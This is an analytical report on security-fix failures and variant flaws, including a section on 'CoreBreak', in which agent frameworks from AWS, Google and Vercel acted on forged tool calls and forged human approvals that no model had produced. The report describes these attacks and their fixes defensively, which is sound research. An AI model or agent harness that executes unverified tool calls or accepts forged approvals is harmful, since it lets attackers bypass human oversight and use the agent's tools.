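A maintainer using InfraScope would waste much less time on false alarms. It still missed 45 of the 69 flaws that the researchers counted as real, so a clean result is weak evidence that a project is safe. The researchers describe the 69 as the merged reports of the three tools, but those tools found at most 59 real flaws between them, so at least ten must have come from somewhere else. The researchers also decided for themselves which reports were real. The firmest figure is the 11 findings that others have acknowledged, four of which have CVEs, and those 11 include findings from a separate test on the agent program OpenClaw.

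Many of the tool's misses happened because it stopped after three rounds through each project. When the researchers raised the limit, it reported flaws it had missed in GPT-SoVITS, a speech program, after the eighth round and at about three times the cost. A determined attacker could pay for the extra rounds as easily as a maintainer could.

Most of the false alarms involved sinks that work as intended. In one, InfraScope flagged a component that runs whatever code its own authorized user types into a notebook. The disputes over Langflow and MCP involved the same problem. A search can find where code runs, but whether that is a flaw depends on whom the product trusts.

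One published flaw can point to many others. The LLaMA-Factory flaw led InfraScope to 12 of its findings, in ms-swift and two other projects, and a request-forgery flaw in the agent program AutoGPT led it to six in AutoGen and Langflow. (Some findings count towards more than one original flaw.) In the OpenClaw test, the researchers began with a flaw in OpenClaw's list of approved commands and ended with one that let untrusted web pages give instructions to its Android app, which the tool found only after they corrected a mistake in how it had sorted the files. Both flaws involve a missing check on who is giving the instruction, but so many other flaws do too that calling one a variant of the other starts to stretch the term.

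A simpler search works when the mistake involves one function. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, had a model turn a single patch into a rule, such as "check whether this function failed before using its result". A conventional program then listed every use of the function, and the model judged each one. They found 22,568 possible violations in the Linux kernel from 135 patches, checked 400 by hand and confirmed 246 (about 62%). Many of these would cause crashes or wasted memory rather than a break-in. One kernel function had 197 uses, and developers had already added the same missing check in 16 separate patches.

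This method might also have worked on ms-swift, because its sink is a well-known PyTorch function that anyone can search for by name. A maintainer would then have had to work out whether a stranger's file could reach that function, and the command line made that harder.

### CoreBreak: tool calls that no model had made

An agent's model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use, and the surrounding software carries it out. That software should run only calls that the model produced. In August 2026 Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, told the Black Hat security conference that agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel did not check whether the model had produced a call, and acted on forged data that had the right format. They call the pattern CoreBreak.

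An attacker using prompt injection has to mislead the model. In several of these attacks the model never ran, so its instructions and content filters could not help, as The Hacker News (2026) explained. The conditions differed a good deal between products:

| Software | What the attacker needed | Fix | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore harness, a managed service for running agents (CVE-2026-18830) | A login with permission to call the agent | Server rejects tool calls in the caller's final message | Filters input |
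| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), approval step (CVE-2026-18236) | A way to add or alter events in the session history | Approval must match the recorded call | Checks origin against the history |
| Google's ADK, resumable mode (no separate CVE) | A way to submit a user message containing a tool call, with a non-default mode on | ADK rejects tool calls in user messages | Filters input |
| Vercel's connectors for the coding agents Codex and OpenCode (CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651) | Code already running in a Linux sandbox, and an active session with tools outside it | One-time permission tied to a model's call | Checks origin |

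Vercel's fix is the most thorough. Its connectors used to trust any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper program, which malicious code in the sandbox could imitate. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, a request now needs a short-lived permission that matches the tool and input of a model call the connector detected. Both packages had the same flaw, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) confirms for the OpenCode package, and Vercel released both fixes on 10 July.

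Google's approval fix depends on the session history being genuine. ADK lets developers require a person's approval before an agent uses a sensitive tool. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), ADK did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed approval, or that the approval matched the original call. Version 2.5.0, released on 16 July, added these checks. But the attacker can already tamper with the history, and one who could also plant the original call might pass the check that the approval matches it. The advisory does not address that case.

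AWS's fix is the simplest. The harness refuses any tool call in the final message from a caller, whichever tool it names. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) adds that an attacker could reach only the tools configured on that agent. Refusing every such call avoids the gaps of a blocklist, a problem AWS has had elsewhere. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributed a flaw in the company's AgentCore software kit to an incomplete blocklist. The flaw was in a function that installs Python packages in a sandbox, and in July AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) reported another flaw of the same type in that function.

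AWS's filter closes one entry point but doesn't check whether a call came from the model, so The Hacker News was generous to AWS in concluding that all three companies had arrived at the same control. AWS does make that check elsewhere in the harness. According to its *Security and access controls*, when the caller's own program carries out a tool call, the harness stores the model's request and accepts only a matching result.

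Google had another problem with a blocklist in September. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026) describes how outsiders could run code through the replay of a crafted test session in ADK versions 2.0.0 to 2.6.0 with a common testing tool installed. The title attributes the flaw to an incomplete denylist, a list of modules that code may not use. The affected versions include 2.5.0, which already had the CoreBreak fixes. As in CoreBreak, an outsider supplies session data that the software acts on, but the missing check is probably different.

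### The shortcut that stayed in Strands

Ingber and Ivgi say that AWS built the AgentCore harness on Strands, its open-source framework for agents. Strands for Python has a shortcut that runs a tool without calling the model if the latest message contains a tool call. Its developers added this deliberately, and the Strands Agents release notes list it under features. In April 2026 a contributor warned that outsiders might inject such calls and proposed removing the shortcut. The maintainers closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it. By 5 August AWS had fixed the managed service, but the shortcut was still in the Strands code.

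The researchers said AWS considered this the customer's responsibility and changed the documentation instead of the code. The resulting page, Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, tells developers to build an agent's message history from their own application and never from input a caller can shape. It tells developers who must accept such input to remove any tool calls from the end of it.

There is a fair argument for this. A framework cannot determine whether a message came from a stranger or from the developer's own database, and Strands is safe in an application that accepts only plain text from users and stores the conversation history itself. But if the researchers are right that the harness runs on Strands, AWS's own engineers left this check out of a service they built on it. Outside developers with only the warning page to guide them seem likely to do the same. Removing the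 shortcut might have affected users little, because Strands also has a narrower mechanism that resumes an interrupted agent from a call the agent itself had stored.

AWS says customers who run their own agent code on AgentCore, without the harness, get "no server-side protection" against forged tool calls. In the same documentation, AWS warns that callers who can change certain model settings can redirect a request, with the session's credentials, to an address they choose. A similar weakness in LiteLLM was assigned CVE-2026-59823, but AWS leaves it to customers to prevent the AgentCore version. A cross-project CVE count like Dong and colleagues' will therefore miss repeats of a mistake that a vendor regards as documented behaviour.

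### What a patch tells people elsewhere

Vercel fixed a related flaw before CoreBreak became public. On 10 June it merged a public code change that stopped people from forging tool approvals, the weakness Google fixed in ADK 36 days later. Vercel credited Claude and Anthropic's security team. Anyone who read that change could have asked whether other agent software checked its approvals, although there is no sign that Google's fix began that way. Vercel made signed approvals optional, so applications that do not turn them on lack that part of the protection.

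Wu and colleagues warn that a bug report can show attackers a pattern that remains unfixed in other projects, and Dong and colleagues withheld the details of flaws that were still open. Neither paper shows attackers using a flaw reported in one project to attack another, and the CoreBreak advisories do not address whether anyone exploited those flaws. But outsiders can search for the same flaw in other projects using only public code and a published advisory.

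The person who reports a flaw is often the first to understand the pattern, so they are well placed to warn similar projects. Ingber and Ivgi gave working examples to the affected companies and have not published them. LLaMA-Factory's flaw, by contrast, was public for about five weeks before ms-swift's advisory, though ms-swift's maintainers may have known earlier.

How many people a fix protects also depends on where it is made. PyTorch's safer default reached every project that used a recent version, including those whose developers had never heard of the problem. AWS put its check in a service that reportedly sits on top of Strands, so the check didn't protect others who build on Strands. Changing a shared component can fix a mistake in all the projects that use it, but projects that share only a purpose, such as Google's and Vercel's agent software, have to be checked one by one.

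## How often security fixes fail and attackers return

The products discussed so far drew attention because someone had found a problem in them, so their histories can't show how often fixes fail in general. Some researchers have counted how many of a large set of published fixes left the flaw open, and found roughly 3% to 7%. Others have counted how many of a set of attacks used a variant of a flaw that was already public, and found 25% to 50%. The two results are compatible because attackers don't choose flaws at random. Neither kind of count covers AI platforms as a group.

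### Failed fixes as a share of all fixes

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined 4,080 fixes for 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. Li and Paxson searched each project's change history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE or the original fix, and found that about 22% of the CVEs had more than one change. They excluded 242 CVEs whose changes all came within 24 hours, assuming that developers had split one fix into pieces. They then read a random sample of 50 of the remaining 440 CVEs.

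In 26 of the 50 cases, the first fix had not fully closed the flaw, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. Scaled up to all 3,094 CVEs, about 7% of fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced a new error. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone puts the share of incomplete fixes anywhere between about 5% and 9%. Li and Paxson think their figures are too low, because they could find a follow-up only when developers had mentioned the earlier change, and because problems in recent patches might not have surfaced yet.

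A typical incomplete fix in the sample stayed that way for half a year. The harmful ones typically took a month to correct.

Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, covered far more flaws with a simpler method. They took every CVE up to May 2025 whose NVD entry linked to a code change in an open-source project. Of these 25,113 CVEs, 1,646 had more than one patch. Three researchers worked out by hand why each of the 1,646 had needed several, placing some in more than one category.

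| Reason for several patches | CVEs | Share of all 25,113 |
|---|---|---|
| The same flaw in several versions or projects | 830 | 3.3% |
| The same flaw in several places in one version | 30 | 0.1% |
| A temporary workaround, then a full fix | 16 | 0.1% |
| Separate changes to documentation or tests | 128 | 0.5% |
| The first fix was incomplete | 641 | 2.6% |
| The first fix introduced a new bug | 119 | 0.5% |

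About half of the multi-patch cases involve no failure, because a project that maintains three versions of its software has to patch each of them.

One of the incomplete fixes concerned a Linux file system that read a number from the disk and used it without checking it. The first patch addressed the right route and added a check in the right place, rejecting any number above a maximum. But the program stored the number in a form that could be negative, so a very large value could become negative and pass the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later.

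### Why one study found 2.6% and the other 7%

The 2.6% is a lower bound on incomplete fixes, mainly because of how the NVD works. Li and Paxson note that its analysts seldom revisit an entry after publishing it, so a correction made months later may never appear there. Developers also fix some flaws without telling anyone. And when a researcher finds that a fix was incomplete, the remaining problem often gets its own CVE, which leaves the original entry with a single patch. That happened with Langflow's code validator and with the template route in PraisonAI, so Qi and colleagues' method would probably have counted the first fix in each case as a success.

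Some entries are wrong. A user pointed out that the entry for a flaw in the text editor Vim linked to the wrong change. The developer agreed but did not ask for a correction, writing "I only care about fixing problems, I don't care much about the bookkeeping."

In another respect the 2.6% is too high, because many of those fixes were incomplete only briefly. Qi and colleagues give the delay for 518 of the 641. Developers finished 336 within a day, probably before most users could install the incomplete version. Another 145 took up to a month, and 37 took longer. Only 182, or 0.7% of all the CVEs, are known to have stayed incomplete for more than a day.

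Li and Paxson had already excluded anything finished within a day, so their 7% should be compared with a figure near 1%, which is a wider gap than the headline figures suggest. Most of the gap probably comes from where the researchers looked. Li and Paxson found several changes for 11.5% of their CVEs in the NVD alone, and for 22% once they had searched the projects' own histories. The NVD seems to include mistakes that developers notice at once and leave out those found half a year later, which give attackers time.

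A reasonable starting estimate is that 7% of released fixes are incomplete, but this figure is based on 50 cases and data that ends in 2016.

### How fixes go wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 26 failed Linux kernel fixes in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*. They found the cases by searching 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the sample shows how fixes fail but not how often. The 12% rate they quote comes from Li and Paxson and seems to be the sum of the two shares. Counting cases with both problems only once gives about 11%. Most of the kernel fixes were wrong for 50 to 200 days, much closer to Li and Paxson's half a year than to Qi and colleagues' single day. One typing error, which cleared the wrong variable, went unnoticed for more than four years.

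Liu and colleagues describe three causes:

- Developers treated the symptom. In one case they removed a check that was crashing the system, and this created a memory error.
- They understood the cause but overlooked similar code. A fix for several file systems left out one called tmpfs.
- They made a new mistake while writing the fix, for example by putting a check where the program could skip it.

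The failure that leaves a variant open is also the easiest to search for: developers fix one piece of code and overlook similar code elsewhere. Liu and colleagues examined the fixes for 1,615 kernel CVEs to find cases where developers had made the same change in many similar places. They then checked these cases by hand for places the developers had missed, and confirmed two.

In one case, developers corrected a memory flaw in 2017 in the code for about a dozen types of processor. A year later, other developers added support for a processor called NDS32 by reusing existing kernel code, but they did not carry over the correction. The flaw came back because each processor had its own copy of the code, and each copy needed the correction separately. The 2017 patch was complete when it shipped, so a thorough search at the time could not have prevented this.

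The other omission was a missing length check in several drivers for television receivers. By the time Liu and colleagues noticed, the maintainers had already added the checks as an ordinary bug fix, without a CVE. Neither of the larger counts would have included this case.

Qi and colleagues tested whether software could predict that a first patch was incomplete. They trained seven machine-learning detectors on ordinary vulnerabilities, then ran them on code from before and after the final fix. The detectors were right 43% to 49% of the time, while always answering "still vulnerable" would have been right 57% of the time. The detectors often gave the same answer for all versions of a function, because a patch changes only a few lines. The researchers excluded large language models because their training data might have included the flaws, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools.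 STAR Labs' use of Claude on LiteLLM suggests that current models, guided by experts, do considerably better.

### Attacks that reuse known flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. In 2019, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, began reviewing each year's known cases. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-days from 2020 (25%) were closely related to flaws that were already public.

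Stone calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of the reported flaw, and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, so that no variants remain. Stone wrote that vendors often block only the path shown in the example attack, which leaves the fix incomplete.

One group of attackers used four similar flaws in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine within about two years, exploiting each one the same way. After one of Microsoft's patches, the original demonstration of the flaw still worked. Microsoft released another patch two months later, and by January 2020 the attackers were using the next variant.

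In 2020, attackers exploited a flaw in a Windows printing component that differed from an earlier one only in the type of message that reached the same unsafe memory copy. Microsoft's June 2020 patch changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw but did not remove it. The company completed the fix in January 2021, four months after it received a report of the problem, by checking every copy operation.

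The 25% figure is generous. Stone doubted that anyone had exploited one of the six flaws, in Firefox, because nobody had found a way to trigger it without crashing the program. Another, in Apple's version of some font code, was related to a flaw reported six years earlier in Microsoft's separate version. Stone accepted that Apple would not necessarily have been expected to pick that up. Excluding the Firefox flaw entirely and no longer counting Apple's as related to an earlier one would make the share 4 of 23, or about 17%.

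Stone's (2022) mid-year review found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days known by 15 June 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four of those were variants of zero-days from 2021.

In two of the nine, the vendor had blocked the sequence of steps that the earlier exploit used but had not fixed the cause, and attackers reached the same flaw by a different path. One flaw was in win32k, the part of Windows that manages windows on the screen, and the other was in the Chromium browser's code for handling access to some objects' properties. The Chromium flaw was related to others from 2016 and 2021. Its 2022 fix was also incomplete, and the remaining problem needed its own CVE.

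The other cases need different remedies. Apple had added a check to an iPhone component for sizes that were too large but not for sizes that were too small. A flaw in Google's Pixel phones was a known Linux bug in a different part of the system. Two vendors had each patched a flaw and later undone the fix by accident. The "variants" in these figures therefore include some failures that searching for other routes would not have caught.

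Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, counted 17 variants among the 41 zero-days of 2022, or 41%, down from 50% in the first half of the year. More than 20% of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. If Google did not reclassify any of the earlier cases, about 8 of the 23 zero-days added after mid-June were variants, so the 50% partly reflects the small number of cases.

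### A complete fix that disappeared

One of the two accidental reversals was in Safari. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traced it through nine years of changes to WebKit, the browser's engine. The flaw let the browser release memory that it was still using to store page history. In 2013 the developers had a report of only one route, but they changed every function that handled this memory so that each one kept hold of it until it had finished. This closed the other routes too, including the one that attackers would eventually use. The developers also added a test.

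In December 2016 a developer cleaning up the code removed the protection from one of those functions. The change touched 95 files, and Stone thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to review the security effects of each line. The removal reintroduced the flaw, which remained for about five years until Apple fixed it as a zero-day in January 2022.

The test missed the mistake because it tried only the route in the 2013 report, which other protections from 2013 still blocked. A test for each route, as in Garware's method, would probably have caught it. Stone thought the 2013 developers had followed good practice and saw no easy answer to what anyone should have done differently.

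This case is evidence that a thorough root-cause fix is not always enough, since this one lasted less than four years. The rule depended on how each function was written, so a later developer could drop it from one of them without any warning.

### Zero-day counts since 2023

Google has continued its yearly reviews, and the totals change as more old attacks come to light or Google widens its sources. This table combines the 2021 and 2022 figures that Stone gave in 2023 with figures from Stone and Sadowski (2024), *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*; SecurityWeek, *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*; and Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), *Look What You Made Us Patch*.

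| Year | Google's earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 106 |
| 2022 | 41 | Fewer than 65 |
| 2023 | 97 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 | |

These reviews do not include the exact later figure for 2022, but Stone and Sadowski wrote that the 97 zero-days for 2023 were over 50% more than the year before. The 2021 and 2022 figures probably rose because Google combined its records with those of Mandiant, a security company it owns. The increase makes the 41% share of variants for 2022 less reliable, since the share could be as low as 27% if none of the added zero-days were variants.

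The 2025 review sorts zero-days by product, vendor and attacker but does not count variants, so it can't show whether vendors' patches have become more thorough since 2022. It shows attackers moving towards business software, which accounted for a record 43 of the 90 zero-days. In security and networking equipment, Charrier and colleagues often found missing input checks and incomplete authorization, which are also common in AI platforms.

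An attack in late 2025 shows what counts of fixes can miss. It combined three flaws in SonicWall remote-access equipment, two of which the company had already patched. One of those two let an attacker run code, and SonicWall had fixed it in March 2024 without announcing the fix or requesting a CVE. Neither Li and Paxson nor Qi and colleagues could include a fix without a CVE, so their data can't show whether this one held. The fix encrypts the data an attacker would need to alter, but the equipment still unpacks that data in the same dangerous way. Charrier and colleagues note that another flaw that leaked the encryption key would bring the risk back.

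Girnus (2025), in *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024*, reports that "narrow patching" is common and that attackers quickly get around such patches. Girnus works for Trend Micro, which sells protection against these attacks, and the report gives one team's general impression, which is weaker evidence than a count.

### How a few failed fixes can supply many attacks

A 3% failure rate for fixes is compatible with 41% of zero-days being variants, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose vendors fix 10,000 flaws and 2.6% of the fixes are incomplete, which leaves 260 flaws partly open. Suppose also that 10,000 other flaws are unreported, and that attackers are much more likely to exploit a leftover flaw than an unreported one. The 260 leftover flaws could then account for 41% of zero-days.

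| | Leftover flaws | Unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Number available | 260 | 10,000 |
| Chance that attackers exploit each one | 10% | 0.37% |
| Number exploited | 26 | 37 |

Of the 63 flaws that attackers exploit, 26 (41%) were left open by incomplete fixes. Yet 9,740 of the 10,000 fixes work, and only about one in 385 leaves open a flaw that attackers then exploit. An organisation deciding whether to install a patch would be wrong to treat 41% as the chance that the patch will fail.

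The example depends on attackers being 27 times as likely to exploit a leftover flaw. The preference has to be stronger when leftovers are rare and weaker when they are common:

| Share of attacks that use variants | Preference needed if 2.6% of fixes fail | Preference needed if 7% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13 times | 5 times |
| 41% | 27 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 38 times | 14 times |

A tenfold preference seems believable. The earlier patch or report shows attackers where to look, and they may be able to reuse most of their old exploit, as the Internet Explorer group did. The real preference could be smaller, because Stone's variants also include fixes that were accidentally reversed and flaws shared between products, which increases the number of leftover flaws attackers can use.

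It could also be much larger, since nobody knows how many unreported flaws there are. If there were 100,000 instead of 10,000, every figure in the table would be ten times as high. Defenders also study known attacks and may recognise similar ones more easily, so variants could make up a larger share of the zero-days they catch than of those attackers use.

Stone wrote in 2022 that more comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of that year's zero-days up to June. This is a fair claim about those flaws, but it is less clear that there would have been half as many attacks, because a well-funded group that loses a variant can look for a new flaw. Stone's stated goal is more modest: attackers should have to start from scratch each time. In the example, perfect fixes would cut the number of exploited flaws from 63 to 37 only if the attackers replaced none of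 the 26 they lost.

A vendor also can't tell in advance which 260 of its 10,000 fixes have failed. It would have to re-examine them all or start with the flaws that attackers have already exploited, since such flaws led to more than a fifth of the 2022 zero-days. The second option is practical for AI platforms because their lists of exploited flaws are short.

### Applying the figures to AI platforms

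The kernel cases and many zero-days involve memory errors, while the Langflow, Dify and LiteLLM flaws mostly involved missing checks, exposed data and code that ran when it should not have. Qi and colleagues found that some of these types rank higher among CVEs with several patches than among CVEs with one. Exposure of sensitive information ranked second instead of ninth, and code injection ranked tenth instead of sixteenth. The researchers suggest that closing an information leak often means changing both who may see the data and how the program handles it. A CVE can have several patches without any of them having failed, but based on these rankings, typical AI platform flaws may take more work to fix.

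The 7% figure may be too low for AI platforms if longer fixes leave more room for error. The median security fix in Li and Paxson's study changed 7 lines, and most fixes stayed within one function. The official fixes in the LiLCVE benchmark were longer, and those for flaws that involve a model were about six times as long as Li and Paxson's median. The two studies count lines differently, so only a gap that large is meaningful.

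The zero-day figures apply less directly to AI platforms because they cover flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed, mostly in phones, browsers, operating systems and business equipment, and often by spy agencies or the companies that sell them tools. Many attacks on AI platforms use flaws that the developers had already fixed, on servers whose owners had not upgraded. Google's definition excludes those attacks, so a high share of variants among zero-days does not weaken the case for upgrading promptly. The nearest equivalent in Stone's 2022 list is Confluence, a wiki program that companies run on their own servers, where attackers exploited a variant of a flaw from a year earlier.

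Langflow shows a similar pattern. Attackers used three flaws that the 2025 login check had left open in default installations, and at least three others that did not come from a failed fix. Half is a large share, but it is based on six flaws in one product, and the three that were left open all trace back to one weak patch.

AI platforms are young, and failed fixes take time to show up. If a failed fix typically goes unnoticed for half a year, people would only now be finding the problems in many of the patches that Paperclip and LiteLLM released in the spring of 2026. The delay may be shorter for these products, since STAR Labs found its next way into LiteLLM within days and AI-assisted scanners now routinely look for variants. A count of failed fixes made at the end of 2026 would still be too low for recent releases.

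Nobody has yet directly measured how often fixes to AI platforms fail. A study that went further than Garware's pilot would draw published fixes at random and test every route to each sink. If 7 of 100 fixes failed, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. A sample of that size could show whether fixes fail much more often on AI platforms than in older open-source software, but it could not detect a small difference.

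## Web and software flaws before and after a design change

Testing whether a redesign reduces flaws requires counts of the same class of flaw before and after it. Counts of failed fixes cannot show this, and no AI platform has a long enough record for the comparison. Langflow's safer login default, for example, is only six weeks old. Google has published before-and-after counts for two older problems, web pages that run an attacker's text as code and programs that misuse memory. The logging library Log4j allows a smaller comparison of patching and redesign in one product, because it restricted a dangerous feature and then removed most of it four days later.

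### Cross-site scripting at Google

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as code in someone else's browser, where it can read whatever that person sees on the site. The ChuanhuChatGPT flaw, which let HTML written by a model run in a user's browser, was an example. In the talk *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*, Google security engineer Bjarki said that XSS accounted for more than a third of what Google paid outside researchers for reporting flaws in 2018.

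Browsers have about 60 operations that can run text as code, including one that inserts HTML into a page. A developer who uses any of them has to know whether an outsider could have influenced the text, which may have passed through several servers and a database first. If the developer gets this wrong in code that runs in the browser, the resulting flaw is called DOM-based XSS.

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) describes how Google took this judgement away from individual developers. From early 2018, the company's compiler, the program that checks code and prepares it for release, rejected JavaScript that used the dangerous operations directly. Developers had to use replacements that accept only special types of value, such as "safe HTML". They can create such a value by writing the text directly in the program's code, by filling in a template that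 neutralises whatever users supply, or by running the text through a sanitizer, which strips out anything that could run as code. If none of these works, a security expert has to approve an exemption.

The compiler only has to check the type of value that reaches the sink, not where the text came from. Tools that trace data from input to sink can lose track of it, as they would at the command line in ms-swift. If developers who add features later forget the rule, their code normally does not compile. Vercel's fix for forged tool calls works on a similar principle, since its connectors now act only on a permission tied to a call the model made.

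Google at first exempted its old code so that it would still compile, then reduced the exemptions. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of its more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption. Over the five months that Wang and colleagues examined, its tens of thousands of engineers requested an average of fewer than eight new exemptions a week.

One of Google's busiest products had 10 DOM-based XSS flaws in the year before it adopted the rules, two during the year of conversion and one in the year after. These numbers are small, and a team that has just had a bad year may be more likely to convert. The company-wide trends are stronger evidence. DOM-based XSS fell as a share of the serious flaws that outsiders reported, and a growing proportion of the remaining cases were in old code that did not follow the rules, even though the amount of such code was shrinking. Better testing should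 have reduced flaws in old and new code alike, so this pattern suggests that the rules contributed to the decline.

The compiler does not check all code, because some reaches the browser through outside libraries or unusual build systems. Trusted Types, a browser feature that grew out of this work, enforces the same rule while the page runs. On a site that turns it on, the dangerous operations reject plain text and accept only values that have passed through a function the site designates, called a policy. Kotowicz (2021), in *Trusted Types*, re-examined DOM-based XSS cases that Google's compile-time checks had missed and estimated that the feature would have prevented at least 61% of them. By July 2021 more than 130 services enforced it, and Google had seen no DOM-based XSS in any of them.

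That was an early count, and some of the benefit may come from the conversion work, which forces engineers to look at every dangerous call. When Microsoft converted its code editor, Visual Studio Code, a checking tool found 108 violations, three-quarters of them trivial to fix. Kotowicz expected the remaining flaws to come from faulty sanitizers, an old framework that mixes templates with code, and old code that Google had let through. Bentkowski, a security researcher, also warned PortSwigger that a policy can contain a mistake. But reviewing the policies involves far less code than reviewing every dangerous call.

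Dworken and Weichselbaum (2025) report in *Secure by Design* that XSS flaws in Google's applications fell by more than a factor of ten, although the company had more applications and paid larger rewards for reports. Over three years, hundreds of applications built on its safest frameworks received fewer than one XSS report a year in total. The security team maintains these frameworks, which turn on many protections by default. An attack on a server-built page would have to get past the type checks, the template system and a browser rule that limits which scripts may run. Google added these protections together, so its record cannot show how much each one contributed.

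Other developers can now use part of this design without Google's compiler. According to MDN's *Trusted Types API*, the feature has worked in the latest versions of the main browsers since February 2026. Firefox 148 also has a safer replacement for the method that inserts HTML, which cleans the text automatically. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) recommends combining the two, so that the browser allows the safe method and blocks the others. The combination would suit AI chat interfaces, which often display model-written HTML, though people with older browsers may not be protected.

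### Memory flaws in Android

A memory flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, for example beyond the end of a list. In C and C++, programmers have to prevent this themselves each time. The Rust language has rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long, and its compiler rejects code that breaks them. Rust programs also check that list positions are valid as they run. Developers can bypass some of these rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's phone operating system.

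Around 2019, Android's developers began writing new features in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. The shares in this table come from Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025), and the count for 2019 comes from Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024).

| Year | Memory flaws as a share of all Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory flaws |
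|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
| 2025 | Below 20% | |

The number of memory flaws in Android also fell by about 84% in five years, despite a slight rise in 2023, so their falling share was not simply a result of other flaws becoming more common. The total could fall even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, because few new memory flaws were being introduced and fewer old ones remained over time.

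The gap is wider when measured per line of code. Vander Stoep counted one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against a historical rate of roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on a single case in fairly new code, so it will probably rise as people find more. But even with ten more flaws in those 5 million lines, the density would be about 2 per million, still hundreds of times lower than in the older code.

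The one Rust case, CVE-2025-48530, was in a program that decodes images. Its developers made the mistake in an unsafe block and fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, puts inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory, so an attempt to exploit the flaw would have crashed the program instead of succeeding. The older protection was therefore still useful in Rust code. Google is still trying to persuade phone makers to make that allocator mandatory.

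### What else changed at the same time

While Google was changing its designs, it also improved its testing tools, offered outside researchers larger rewards for reporting flaws, and wrote a lot of new code. Any of these could have changed the flaw counts, so the case for the redesign is stronger where there is similar software without the new design to compare against.

Android's other vulnerabilities provide one such comparison. If the 223 memory flaws in 2019 were 76% of the total, there were about 70 others. The same calculation gives about 115 others for 2024. Better reviewing or testing in general should have reduced both kinds, and more searching would have raised both, but memory flaws fell sharply while the others increased. This rules out most general explanations, but not work aimed only at memory flaws. Google suggests that its efforts to make the old code safer may have contributed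 to the decline.

The difference might also come from who writes the Rust code, but Vander Stoep reports considerable overlap between the developers who write Rust and C++ for Android. Among medium and large changes, the team reversed C++ ones about four times as often as Rust ones. That comparison measures faults in general rather than vulnerabilities, but it makes it less likely that better programmers alone explain the Rust record.

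Counts of reported XSS depend on where researchers look. Larger rewards should attract more reports, which makes the decline in reports more impressive. But bounty hunters who learn that Google's newer applications rarely have XSS may look elsewhere, and the count would then fall further than the number of flaws.

Wang and colleagues considered a controlled experiment too difficult at Google's scale, and the company's own staff produced all the Google figures. Outsiders can check Android's security bulletins but not the XSS reports. The redesign is still the most likely main cause, because the declines in flaws were large and concentrated in the code or the class of flaw that the new design covered.

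Smaller projects may find such a change harder to make. Wang and colleagues say adoption was practical at Google partly because the company keeps most of its code in one place, compiles it all with the same tools and requires a review of every change. An open-source AI platform may do all three for its own code, but its users' plugins and custom components come from elsewhere.

### Log4j in December 2021

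Log4j is a free Java library that thousands of programs use to write their logs. It replaces references called "lookups" with the data they point to. In July 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a contributed feature that connected lookups to JNDI, a Java service that finds data by name. JNDI could fetch that data, including code, from another server. Log4j also carried out lookups in the text it was logging, which often came from strangers. It had no rule to treat logged text only as data and never act on it.

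An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw CVE-2021-44228 on 24 November 2021. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, released a fix on 10 December, a day after the flaw became public. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, describes what followed, and Apache's *Security* page explains each flaw.

| Version | What the developers changed | Flaw found next |
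|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Turned off lookups in log messages by default; limited one kind of JNDI lookup to the same machine | CVE-2021-45046, 14 December: other logged values could still trigger lookups in some configurations |
| 2.16.0 | Removed lookups in messages; turned off JNDI by default | CVE-2021-45105, 18 December: a lookup that referred to itself could crash the program |
| 2.17.0 | Stopped the endless loop | CVE-2021-44832, 28 December: someone who could edit the logging settings could run code through JNDI |
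| 2.17.1 | Limited the JNDI names that database logging may use | None that lets logged text trigger a lookup |

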